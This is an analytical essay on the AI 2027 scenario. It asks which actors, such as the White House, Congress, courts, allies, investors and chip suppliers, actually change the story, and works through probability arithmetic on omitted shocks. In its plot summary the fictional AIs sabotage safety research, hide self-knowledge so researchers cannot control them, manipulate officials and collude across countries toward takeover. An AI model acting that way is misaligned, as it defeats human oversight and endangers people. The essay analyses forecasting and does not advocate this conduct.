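# Actors missing from AI narrative forecasts

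## Who decides and who only watches in AI 2027

A dated AI scenario, sometimes called a narrative forecast, is a story about how advanced AI might develop, told period by period with dates and often with numbers. Its writer commits to a sequence of events, in which this company trains that model in this month and that government reacts in the next. In the more usual planning exercise, planners pick a couple of uncertain variables and sketch a future for each combination. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, crosses fast or gradual progress with centralised or decentralised development and arrives at five core scenarios with ten endings.

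*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed stories of this kind. It was published on 3 April 2025 and starts in the middle of that year, with most of the action in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work on governance at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit funded mainly by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. His co-authors are the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, who both came from AI policy work, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the team's material as a story. In an earlier attempt, the 2021 post "What 2026 Looks Like", Kokotajlo got many things wrong but correctly predicted chip export controls and $100 million training runs. He also promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond but, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, could not write it while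 his job at OpenAI limited what he could speculate about in public.

The authors wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started over, many times. Along the way they ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a situation in assigned roles, and collected comments from more than 100 people. In the web version they give their goal as "predictive accuracy" and say they are not recommending anything. They later added a note explaining that 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year for human-level AI, and that their median dates, by which they gave it a 50% chance of having arrived, were somewhat later.

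It matters who gets to make decisions in AI 2027 because people in power have read it. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, cites an interview in which US Vice President JD Vance said he had read the scenario. Gyges also complains that readers broadly take it as a cautionary tale about competition with China, which is arguably a fair reading given its cast.

### The terms and the plot

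*Compute* is the computing power, mostly in specialised chips, that trains and runs AI models. A *frontier lab* is a company that develops the most capable models. The scenario's leading lab, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, are fictional. OpenBrain stands in for whichever real American company might be ahead. By August 2027, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI-relevant compute, all US companies together have 70%, and China has 10%.

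The *progress multiplier* is how many times faster algorithmic research (the search for better training methods, as opposed to buying more chips) goes with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, which OpenBrain reaches in early 2026, the lab makes a week and a half of ordinary algorithmic progress every week. AI 2027 estimates that algorithms account for only about half of all AI progress, so a tenfold multiplier makes overall progress about five times faster. In the story the multiplier is 3 in January 2027, 10 in June, 25 in August and about 50 in September.

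The *takeoff* is the period in which AI systems speed up AI research and capabilities rise from roughly human level to far beyond it. In the faster of the two endings, it lasts nine months, from an AI that outperforms the best human coders in March 2027 to one that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task by December.

In AI 2027, a company called OpenBrain uses its own models to speed up its research, and each model (Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on) helps to build the next. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human and is secretly working against the company. A whistleblower leaks the safety researchers' memo, the public is furious, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee, part company and part government, to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, the committee keeps using it, Agent-5 wins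 the trust of nearly everyone with influence, the American and Chinese AIs secretly strike a bargain, and in 2030 their jointly designed successor kills humanity. In the slowdown ending, the committee pulls back, OpenBrain rebuilds its research around models whose reasoning people can read, and a small group of executives and officials ends up in control of a superintelligence that does what they want.

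### The cast

An actor in AI 2027 is a *deciding actor* if the next entry in the story would have been different had that actor done nothing. A *bystander* is an actor that AI 2027 mentions, sometimes at length, but whose actions don't change the course of the story.

| Actor | What it does | What changes as a result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's leadership | Points its models at AI research, keeps the best ones in-house, argues against a pause | The speed of the takeoff, and who knows about it |
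| The President and White House | Decline to nationalise OpenBrain, order cyberattacks on DeepCent, set up the Oversight Committee | Who oversees OpenBrain; in the slowdown ending, how much compute it has |
| The Oversight Committee | Votes 6–4, one way or the other | Which ending happens |
| China's leadership | Pools the country's labs, steals Agent-2 | DeepCent stays close behind, and this becomes the main argument against pausing |
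| The AIs | Sabotage safety research, shape their successors, negotiate the US–China settlement | The final outcome in both endings |
| A whistleblower | Leaks the memo to the *New York Times* | The backlash, and with it tighter government control |
| Rival US labs | Lobby for rules to slow OpenBrain; later agree to a merger | The lobbying fails; the merger lifts OpenBrain to 50% of world compute (slowdown only) |
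| Congress | Sends subpoenas, passes relief payments | Nothing about AI development |
| Courts | Make no ruling | Nothing directly; fear of their reaction affects one decision in 2028 |
| US allies | Stay in the dark, then protest | Nothing |
| European leaders | Accuse the US, hold summits, call for their own AI effort | Nothing |
| Investors | Pay | The money is always there |
| Chip suppliers | Supply; China considers attacking Taiwan | No choice of theirs changes anything |
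| Insurers | Do not appear | Nothing |

The actors in the first five rows drive nearly all of the story. In January 2027, OpenBrain's leaders decide not to release Agent-2, and that decision determines the rest of the list. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' account, only 200 OpenBrain researchers, 50 government officials and several Chinese spies know the model's full capabilities. The officials come from the White House, the Defense and Energy Departments, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the US AI Safety Institute. The group includes no legislators, judges or foreign allies. From then on, outside actors would have to discover that there was a reason to intervene before they could do so.

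OpenBrain briefs the government on Agent-2 because it wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch, which AI 2027 calls "basically the only actor that can stop them now". The President mostly doesn't use this power. A staffer draws up options ranging from business as usual to full nationalisation, and advisers from the tech industry persuade him to wait. When the trailing labs ask for immediate regulation in July, OpenBrain already has his support. In November, in the race ending, China's leader offers large concessions for a treaty to pause, and the American public mostly favours talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask why anyone would stop while winning, and the President nods. In the slowdown ending, he uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to fold the five trailing labs into OpenBrain's project.

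The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two people changing their minds make the difference between extinction and a fairly happy outcome. The same events precede both votes: the leak, the subpoenas from Congress, the foreign summits, and the poll in which 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. AI 2027 credits "immense public pressure" for the vote to slow down, along with the members' own fears, but the committee is under the same pressure when it votes to race. Public anger is at most one influence on the vote, and AI 2027 treats it as probably not enough, since the race ending was written first, as the more plausible one, and the slowdown was added afterwards to show how things might go better.

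China's leadership decides less than its prominence suggests. Its two important choices are to bring the country's labs together from mid-2026 and to steal Agent-2. Without the theft, DeepCent would presumably be further behind than two months in September 2027, and OpenBrain's leaders cite that two-month gap as a reason to keep using Agent-4 when the safety team asks them to shelve it. China's diplomatic overtures in August and its offer of a pause in November both fail. The two countries do reach a deal in 2028 or 2029, depending on the ending, but AIs work out the real terms.

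By then the AIs are making most of the important decisions. Agent-4 hides what it has learned about reading its own mind, because human researchers could use the knowledge to control it. Agent-5 is extraordinarily good at ordinary lobbying and office politics. In the slowdown ending, the Chinese model DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray its own government, and the American AI accepts in return for most of the resources in space.

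Two smaller, easily overlooked actors also belong with the deciders: the whistleblower and OpenBrain's workforce. Without the whistleblower, the public would not have heard of Agent-4 in October, though the administration was already getting nervous and might have tightened control anyway. The White House wants to replace OpenBrain's CEO with someone it trusts, but drops the idea after employees protest. Both actors are insiders. The whistleblower knows a secret, and the employees can withhold work the project needs, though it is unclear how much the company needs its staff by then, with AIs doing most of the research.

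### The bystanders

Congress gets more attention than any other bystander. After the leak it subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team, which works to make the models pursue their developers' intended goals. Many legislators say that stopping AI is their top priority, but no hearing uncovers anything and no bill to restrict AI reaches the President's desk. AI is by then speeding up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress about 50-fold, so if its lawyers took a month to answer, the lab would make about four years' worth of ordinary progress in that time. In the slowdown ending, Congress passes a few payments for workers who have lost their jobs, modelled on the COVID cheques. In the race ending, its most powerful members get access to Agent-5, and a senator appears as someone Agent-5 can trade favours with.

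AI 2027 gives its reason in a footnote to the February 2027 entry, which calls Congress and the courts "Too slow, too divided and/or deferential to POTUS, too out of the loop." A year and a half later, in the 2028 campaign, the opposition candidate says that Congress should control the AIs. The Vice President answers with the same argument as the footnote, that Congress would be "much too slow", and voters are mostly satisfied.

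Courts do even less, and no judge rules on anything. They come up in that footnote, and lawsuits come up when AI 2027 explains why seizing the rival labs' chips runs into no legal trouble (the labs' leaders agree not to sue). A note cites a real case, Musk v. Altman, as a source of old emails. Courts have some influence in one passage, though they take no action. In March 2028, in the slowdown ending, the Oversight Committee argues about which candidates should get campaign advice from its superhuman AI, and it settles on equal access for both major parties. Some members act on principle, others worry about whistleblowers, and they generally expect that Congress, the public and the courts "wouldn't react well" to a committee that picks the next president. AI 2027 therefore does treat outside institutions as able to constrain the committee, at least on a question that is slow, familiar and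 public. It doesn't apply this to the decision about Agent-4, where the committee apparently doesn't worry about what a judge might do.

America's allies are "out of the loop" in May 2027. OpenBrain had promised to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only external deployment, so the promise doesn't cover models used only inside the company. The EU is also uninformed because OpenBrain has not deployed its best models there. In August the White House gives its Five Eyes intelligence partners some useful information and limited access to Agent-3, to build goodwill in case of a conflict with China. In October the allies learn from the leak that they have been looking at obsolete models. European leaders accuse the US of creating a rogue AI and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in.

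The coalition includes both of America's main adversaries and many of its friends, but the story describes no sanctions, no embargo and not even a reply from Washington. In the slowdown ending, some European leaders call in early 2028 for an independent AI effort, but Europe's capabilities are still insufficient. Countries in the Middle East, Africa and South America watch uneasily.

Inference Magazine's reviewer complains that *AI 2027* casts every country except the US and China as "background extras", and calls this a "Bay Area bubble view". The reviewer argues that labs have to sell their models to pay for research, so other countries will know more about the state of the art than they do in the story. The reviewer also argues that a country that realised how little it knew would be alarmed and do something about it. The first argument rests on a prediction about how labs will behave,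 and *AI 2027* specifically predicts the opposite. The second seems harder to dismiss, because the allies in *AI 2027* are also alarmed, but they respond only by holding summits.

Chip suppliers in AI 2027 matter mostly because of where they are, and they go along with choices that governments and AIs make. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures advanced chips for firms such as Nvidia, supplies more than 80% of America's AI chips. In 2026, Chinese officials therefore discuss blockading or invading Taiwan, and hawks raise the idea again in August 2027. Nobody attacks in either ending, and TSMC itself takes no action. Nvidia's shares rise, and Chinese spies steal Agent-2 from servers that Nvidia designed. Washington tightens its export controls, and in 2028 the world's chip factories start making special chips that can run only AIs that comply with the treaty.

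Investors in *AI 2027* offer even less resistance, and none of them sells, refuses to fund a round or asks a difficult question. OpenBrain has $35 billion of revenue in 2026 and $40 billion of compute costs, so outside money covers the difference and all other costs, including salaries. The stock market rises 30% that year, with OpenBrain and Nvidia among the leaders. In July 2027 investors put billions into start-ups that build products on other companies' models, and in the race ending Wall Street invests trillions in robot factories. The White House points to the boom when it wants to calm voters. The reviewer at Inference Magazine asks where the profit would come from to keep paying for research on this scale.

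Insurers don't appear at all. The only insurance in the story is unemployment insurance, which the government offers to placate the public.

Insurers are the only group on the list that AI 2027 leaves out entirely. The others all eventually know something, most of them object, and some are very angry, but the scenario gives them no action that would slow OpenBrain down or change who controls it. "Missing" therefore mostly means present without effect, and pointing out that Congress and Europe are in the text doesn't answer the critics. The groups' lack of effect doesn't show that the forecast is wrong either, because a forecaster could look hard at Congress and conclude that it really would achieve nothing. But the claim that these groups would object and still achieve nothing needs an argument, and the scenario itself gives it only a footnote or two.

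### Where the authors admit the simplification

*AI 2027* explains that it uses a fictional company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and it imagines OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's single-author series, one researcher objects that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are different companies, close to one another, and that the race between them is a big part of the story. This objection concerns which actors the scenario includes as well as its plot. If three labs were level in the lead, the President would have to deal with three companies, a rival's lobbying might not come too late, and a committee inside one company could not settle the matter by a vote.

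The same researcher calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth". Chip tariffs, wars, sudden laws from Congress and crucial CEOs who turn out to be criminals do occur in the real world. But each is unlikely in any particular form, so a story that always takes the most plausible next step will leave them all out. The MIRI piece adds that the scenario's authors know this and should have said it more visibly.

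AI 2027 acknowledges its uncertainty in scattered places. Its appendices warn that uncertainty grows substantially after 2026, and that progress from AIs that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AIs that beat humans at everything could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than depicted. In a note on the contract between OpenBrain and the Pentagon, the writers say they aren't at all confident about the legal form and picked one for concreteness. They compare forecasting events from October 2027 on to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They also explored many other branches, and they invite readers to write their own from wherever the story first seems to go wrong.

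One appendix to AI 2027 describes how an outside institution, Congress, could matter after the slowdown ending, while the Oversight Committee still controls the AIs. If some committee members plan to subvert democracy, those who object can tell the press or Congress, and Congress would then likely demand control. Congress couldn't do much if all the AIs were working against it, but a split committee can't use the AIs for one side only. Congress would therefore have real influence, and some committee members might give way rather than defend the less democratic position in public. Control could then spread to Congress and perhaps, after an election, to the public. AI 2027 treats both this outcome and a permanent seizure of power by the committee as plausible. It adds that the core of the struggle would most likely have already played out in 2028, when the scenario's Vice President is telling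 voters that Congress is too slow.

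## Why the most likely path leaves these actors out

AI 2027 probably has so few actors in large part because of how the team wrote it. For each period, the writers asked what would happen next and wrote down what seemed most likely. This method includes an actor only if some specific action by that actor seems more likely than inaction. The White House easily qualifies because it has to respond to OpenBrain's briefings. A judge or bond investor usually doesn't, because in any given month a judge will most likely do nothing about AI.

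Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, said on the AI safety podcast AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are worth working through even when any particular one is unlikely. The team aimed for the most plausible story it could tell at that level of detail (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026).

To forecast events up to the end of 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues relied heavily on extending straight-line trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. Extending a trend means assuming that past conditions will continue, and during the years these trends cover, investors kept providing money and chip factories kept delivering. Philip, the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, complained that the team's timelines forecast assumed "no interruptions to capitalization/compute through external factors". Kokotajlo and colleagues reprinted his complaint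 in a round-up of reactions in spring 2025.

### Who gets a seat in the exercises

The 25 or so tabletop exercises could have corrected for this, since a player assigned to the investors has a reason to make them act. But the exercise has few roles for outsiders, at least in later sessions. The announcement for one such session, the *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* run by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, lists roles for the US government, China, the AIs, the press and public, and the managers and safety staff of one top AI company. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions, and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. Play starts in January 2028, when a US company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee, and each half-hour turn covers one to three months.

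The facilitator therefore plays Nvidia, the European Commission, the Supreme Court and every bank while also running the game. These actors can presumably act only when the facilitator thinks of them.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, AI researcher Steven Adler describes a session with about a dozen people. Two played the President and his chief of staff, one played the entire AI safety community, and Adler played the AI, with values set by a dice roll. AI abilities followed the pace of AI 2027, and the players chose how to respond. Someone playing a lender or a chip supplier would have had trouble changing the dates when those abilities arrived, because they were set in advance.

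Other games include different actors. RAND, the American policy research organisation, runs exercises in which participants discuss a crisis under a simulated National Security Advisor and recommend a course to the President (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). All the roles are therefore American officials. D. Scott Phoenix's *The Endgame*, which prompted the essay *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, has roles for about 40 players.

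Sentient Futures, a group concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings as AI advances, ran a version of the AI 2027 exercise with a wider range of actors. According to *AGI Animals Wargame*, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw in September 2025 and played governments, AI labs, meat companies, alternative protein makers, advocates, funders and the media. Some of the outsiders got results. The EU blocked Chinese chicken from AI-run farms on regulatory grounds, and China offered cage-free chicken to gain access. China also signed a deal with the EU for chip components after Washington tightened its export controls. Vegan employees at an AI company held a strike that worked until the labs reached human-level AI and the government ordered the strikers fired.

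The game still ended with the US and China close to war, as an earlier run had. This is weak evidence that including more actors makes no difference, because the players were animal advocates guessing at how governments behave, and the organisers call their own starting scenario amateur. The funders in the game also mostly paid for advocacy, and none had the option of refusing to finance a data centre.

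### A story with the shocks put back in

Three days after AI 2027 came out, Yitz (2025), a member of the forum LessWrong, published *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, a rival version with the same fictional companies. It starts with an escalating trade war in mid-2025. OpenBrain's stock falls, its purchase of billions of dollars' worth of data centres doesn't go through, and many smaller AI companies collapse. By early 2026 America has mostly lost its supply of Taiwanese chips. China invades Taiwan late that year, and TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory to keep it out of Chinese hands. With chips scarce and the public hostile to AI, the President limits the share of chips that OpenBrain can use for itself. America and China both start building replacement foundries, which will take more than four years, so compute is capped for the next half-decade and superhuman AI doesn't arrive before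 2030.

Investors, a chip supplier and the public all help decide the outcome in this version. The other outsiders do about as little as in AI 2027. Congress holds heated sessions, the EU promises a competitive model "any year now", and no court or insurer does anything.

*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* also differs from AI 2027 in its technical assumptions, so Yitz's description of the difference as primarily political isn't quite right. In the "Optimistic" scenario, thousands of copies of China's best model think so alike that they contribute about as much as ten very fast colleagues, and research goes only three times faster. AI 2027's progress multiplier passes that level early in 2027. Part of the delay in reaching superhuman AI therefore rests on a technical guess, and someone who keeps AI 2027's multipliers might doubt that a chip shortage alone could hold it back that long.

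Kokotajlo and colleagues answered that all this could happen, but that they had left out events that were individually less likely than not. If, for illustration, a market crash, a Taiwan war and public unrest each had a 30% chance, the story would include none of them, although at least one would probably happen. They added that shocks like these are part of the reason their median dates are later than their modal one, and that Yitz had written the version in which everything happens at once.

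### What three 30% shocks do to a forecast

The reply's arithmetic is right, provided the shocks are not too closely connected. If they are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so the chance of at least one is 66%. The path with no shocks is still the most likely single path. A crash with no war and no unrest has a chance of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, about 15%, and so does each of the other two shocks on its own. Any particular pair has about a 6% chance, and all three together, which is roughly Yitz's world, about 3%.

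If each shock delays AI by 12 months and the delays add up, the most likely path has no delay. The median delay is 12 months, because there is a 34% chance of no delay and a 78% chance of 12 months or less. The mean delay is 3 × 0.3 × 12, or 10.8 months.

The most likely single path has no delay, but three different paths contain exactly one shock, and together they have a 44% chance. The most likely delay is therefore 12 months. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of ten flips is all heads, but that comes up only about once in 165 tries, so it doesn't show what ten flips usually look like.

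Real shocks are also connected. In Yitz's story, the trade war brings on the crash, the loss of chip imports makes American politicians care less about Taiwan, and the destroyed factory creates the shortage behind the President's order. The table's "Linked" column shows how connections like these change the numbers. There, a crash raises the chance of each of the other two shocks to 50%, and the absence of a crash lowers it to about 21%, so each shock still has a 30% chance overall.

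| Shocks that happen | Delay | Independent | Linked | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 months | 34% | 43% | 70% |
| One | 12 months | 44% | 31% | 0% |
| Two | 24 months | 19% | 18% | 0% |
| All three | 36 months | 3% | 8% | 30% |
| Median delay | | 12 months | 12 months | 0 months |
| Mean delay | | 10.8 months | 10.8 months | 10.8 months |

The mean is the same in every column because it depends only on each shock's individual probability. The median falls to zero when the shocks always come together, because then nothing happens 70% of the time. Correlation between shocks therefore makes the quiet path more likely, which supports the AI 2027 team's argument, but it also makes it much more likely that everything goes wrong at once, which supports Yitz's.

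The same calculation applies to many weak actors. If ten independent outsiders each had a 10% chance of imposing a delay, the chance of at least one delay would be about 65%, but each one's success would be far too unlikely to include in a modal story. Judges, insurers and European regulators might be in this position. The AI 2027 team would presumably put their chances well below 10%, since it expects takeoff to be too fast for them to impose a delay.

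Writing one period at a time makes a forecast even less likely to include a shock. A 30% chance spread evenly over two years is about 1.5% a month, and AI 2027 goes through 2027 month by month. Even a shock with a 90% chance over two years would have only about a 9% chance in any particular month. AI 2027 evidently doesn't select events this mechanically, because it includes the theft of Agent-2 and the whistleblower's leak, although neither was especially likely in that exact month. It seems to include events that are more likely than not over the whole span.

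A writer who always picks the most likely next step can also miss the most likely path. Suppose a crash has a 40% chance and leads to the same long slowdown nine times out of ten, while the 60% chance of no crash splits evenly among three kinds of takeoff. The writer will skip the crash and end up on a path with a 20% chance, even though the path through the crash to the slowdown has a 36% chance.

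The team could also have deliberately included one shock, just as it chose one legal form for OpenBrain's Pentagon contract. A story with one crash would have been less probable than the smooth one (15% against 34%), but it would have had a more typical number of shocks.

The 12-month delay is an invented figure, and the AI 2027 team would probably choose a smaller one. Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, estimated that American tariffs could add 15–17% or more to the cost of a cutting-edge AI data centre. Kokotajlo and colleagues didn't dispute the estimate, but replied that the compute behind the largest AI grows about fourfold a year, so tariffs might delay human-level AI by a few months at most. At that rate, about six weeks of growth makes up for a 17% price rise. They agreed that a recession might matter more, but still expected it to lower an exponential trend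 by a constant percentage. On that view, even a recession that halved every lab's compute would set the labs back only six months.

This answer works well for shocks that hit once and then let growth resume, but Yitz's ruined factory lowers the growth rate itself. If compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold, a sixteenfold increase takes four years instead of two, and the delay lengthens for as long as the shortage lasts. How much an outside actor matters therefore depends heavily on whether it can change the growth rate or only cause a one-time setback.

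### Whether the omissions lean one way

Max Harms, the MIRI researcher who called the scenario unrealistically smooth, argues that surprises can slow AI down more than they can speed it up. If so, leaving them out tends to make the forecast dates too early. His argument seems right for a story like this one. Training a frontier model takes money, chips, electricity, staff and permission at the same time. Losing any one of them stops the work, but getting more of one helps only if it was in short supply. OpenBrain already gets nearly everything it wants, so surprises could slow it down much more than they could speed it up.

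Governments can speed up AI development, though, and some scenario writers have them do so. In AI 2027, China's leadership pools the country's labs into a collective with almost half of China's AI compute and over 80% of its new chips. In the Arms Race scenario from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a state-backed training run in 2027 brings a noticeable leap in the automation of AI research. Even a disaster can speed up development, as in one CFG ending where AI-driven cyberattacks lead to urgent work on closed models for defence, and training compute grows faster than its trend in 2029.

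Allies can also build AI. In the Plateau scenario from the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, European countries announce multi-billion-euro projects, often with private money from the Middle East, and one member state's top company almost catches up with the American and Chinese leaders by the end of 2025. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the British government published in June 2026, describes a real example of deregulation, the shift in US policy from prioritising safety to a growth-first, unregulated approach.

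Most of these boosts take years. A subsidy has to get through a legislature before construction can start, and Yitz allows more than four years for a new foundry, whereas a crash or a blockade can slow AI within weeks. The slow boosts hardly matter in a story that is nearly over by the end of 2027, though they might matter a lot over a decade. A subsidy programme with a 30% chance of bringing AI forward by six months, added to the three independent shocks, lowers the mean delay from 10.8 months to 9 and leaves the median at 12.

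The team's errors so far are more mixed than Harms's argument suggests. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project compared its story with events so far. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the merger of China's AI projects, which was supposed to begin around then, did not seem to have happened. The writers had included this outside push because they thought it likely. Their biggest error concerned the public. They had predicted that 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's poll in 2027, and Kokotajlo and colleagues defended the low figure by saying that the poll is hard to move (climate change got 1%). By mid-2026 the poll hadn't moved at all, although the team thought AI had become much more salient in other ways.

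Harms had expected the public not to take AI seriously even after seeing very advanced models, and AI companies to be more popular than they are in AI 2027. Both changes would weaken public backlash, so a more realistic set of actors would not slow AI development in every way. The omissions probably still make the scenario's dates too early on balance, but by less than the number of missing obstacles suggests.

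### Writing several futures instead

A writer who doesn't want to commit to one path can write several. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that could shape AI, kept nine, and treated each as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold. This gave 512 possible combinations of answers. The team threw out those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten types. After comments from 20 outside experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, it ended up with five scenarios, each with two endings.

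One of the nine questions is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, agree on binding limits for AI development, so Europe has a formal place in the design. CFG discarded other outside factors, including public backlash, a global economic crisis, an end to the chip shortage and a Chinese move against Taiwan. It wanted its nine factors to be as independent of one another as possible, and it left these out because they are "upstream", meaning that they matter by changing the others. This is almost the opposite of the reason in AI 2027. A global recession, for instance, makes it less likely that AI developers can raise the money they need to automate research this decade.

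These actors reappear in the scenarios. Plateau assumes that private funding for new training facilities dries up, and in the Hot War ending an invasion of Taiwan slows the growth of compute. In CFG's figures, the compute used in the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off, and growth slows more sharply in Plateau. Even if the starting rates held for three years, compute would grow about 16-fold in Plateau and 43-fold in Take-off.

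The British government's set also has five scenarios, for 2030. For the first edition, in 2023, officials and more than 70 experts chose five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They cut these to 13 by checking which outcomes could plausibly go together, and the experts voted for the final five. The 2026 edition has six uncertainties and new stories. In Slow Burn, a market correction happens in 2028, and in Open Frontier, a geopolitical conflict disrupts chip supply chains and AI progress slows after 2028. The British government does nothing in any of the five, because the Government Office for Science left British policy out so that officials can test their own policies against each future. That makes sense for policy testing, but it means the set can't show whether a middle power could change the outcome.

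Presenting several scenarios together makes it easier to see how money or chips could run short, and harder to assume that the most likely path will probably happen. But neither the Centre for Future Generations nor the British government estimates how likely its scenarios are. Without probabilities, nobody can calculate a median or mean outcome, and a Taiwan war gets the same space whether its chance is 3% or 30%.

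A set of scenarios ranging from an AI winter to a takeoff is also hard to prove wrong, because one of them will resemble almost any outcome. A single scenario with dates can publicly be proven wrong. The AI 2027 team invited sceptics to bet, and one of them, Jan Kulveit, wagered $800 against the team's $100 that the scenario would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 post. The result is due in April 2028.

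A tree of stories with a probability on every branch would grow too fast for anyone to write. If each of three shocks can arrive in any of eight quarters or not at all, there are already 9 × 9 × 9, or 729, different paths. The AI Futures Project has instead started to vary its main assumptions. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals only a month behind it. That answers one of Harms's objections, though the actors it adds are more labs.

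### What the median dates include

The AI 2027 team's defence of the smooth story depends on its median dates, which are supposed to account for shocks. The story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, according to AXRP, but the team's medians had moved later by publication. The story has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, while Lifland's median was 2030. The team's forecasting model gave December 2028, and Lifland moved it later by instinct to allow for unknown problems.

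The team has since switched to a slightly easier milestone, the automated coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which a company building human-level AI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AIs for software engineering. In that update, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved about a year and a half earlier.

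By mid-2026 the forecast dates had moved slightly earlier again. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that events were moving at about 70–90% of the speed of AI 2027, and that at 75% the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo also made a simpler estimate, with no term for lenders, regulators or chip factories. It assumes that AI currently makes programmers about twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

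The team told Yitz that shocks like these help to explain why its medians are later than 2027. The mid-2026 update weakens that answer. The supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts accounted for government intervention and other non-technical delays, but the team admitted that it had given the question little thought and that some forecasters had left such delays out. Lifland, for example, added years mainly to account for mistakes and gaps in the model. The medians may reflect some of the outsiders' possible effect, but nobody can tell how much.

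The team has now resolved this by making its dates conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. The dates therefore leave out government action to slow AI down, and presumably wars and funding crises too. The team considers this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. Its updated model also simulates the leading lab's training runs, so it can estimate the effect of a policy that reduced the available compute. To estimate when an automated coder will actually appear, readers have to add a delay for the actors and events the forecast omits. With the invented numbers in the table, Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date would become roughly mid-2029 if the shocks were independent, and would barely change if they always came together.

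## Whether a fast and secret takeoff leaves them time

The AI 2027 team has a stronger defence for including so few actors than an argument about which paths are likely. If the decisive year happens inside one company, it hardly matters how many outside institutions would object. A court needs someone to bring a case and a legislature needs a majority, but both have to learn of the problem first, and by then the takeoff may be nearly over.

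The policy writer Anton Leicht had said that labs need revenue and so can't keep their best models to themselves. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied in spring 2025 that the takeoff would last only about a year, and that private demonstrations to investors would keep the money coming for that long. Investors had already valued Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that had never made a product, at $30 billion. The team expected companies to have more freedom to choose what to release, but not to keep everything secret.

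Speed also explains why rival labs matter so little in the story. When Max Harms objected that several companies were level in the race, the team answered that even a small lead in months would become a large gap in capabilities.

The defence works only if the takeoff is both fast and secret. If it is fast but public, outsiders can start work at the beginning of the year. If it is secret but slow, someone will probably leak it, as happens in the story roughly nine months after OpenBrain decides to hold Agent-2 back.

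### The calendar

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027. In July it announces artificial general intelligence (AGI) and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of its best model. The leak about Agent-4 comes in October, and superintelligence arrives in December.

| Who learns | When | What they learn | Months until superintelligence | Years of ordinary algorithmic progress in that time |
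|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, Pentagon, US AI Safety Institute; China, by theft | February | What Agent-2 can do | 10 | 17.5 |
| Congress, courts, the EU, rival labs, investors, chip suppliers, insurers, the public | July | That OpenBrain says it has AGI, and what the weaker model can do | 5 | 15.4 |
| Five Eyes allies | August | Some useful information, with limited access to Agent-3 | 4 | 14.6 |
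| Everyone outside the project | October | That Agent-4 may be working against the company | 2 | 8.3 |

The last column adds up the story's progress multipliers month by month: 3 in February, 4 from March to May, 10 in June and July, 25 in August and 50 from September to November. The totals would be higher if the multiplier kept rising after September.

The White House learns five months before the public does. Those months are half of the takeoff's calendar time but include only about an eighth of its progress, so an outsider who understood the July announcement and acted within a month would still have acted before most of the progress happened. The October leak is much less useful because the committee votes on Agent-4 within weeks of it.

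These numbers depend heavily on the speed of the takeoff. The two months after the leak would become ten months at the slowest speed that Kokotajlo and colleagues consider plausible, and 12 days at the fastest.

The table puts investors with the public because AI 2027 doesn't list them among the people who know about Agent-2. But in the team's reply to Leicht, labs give investors private demonstrations during the takeoff. If that is right, investors belong near the top of the table, and they would be the only outsiders there who could also withhold money.

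### Three tests

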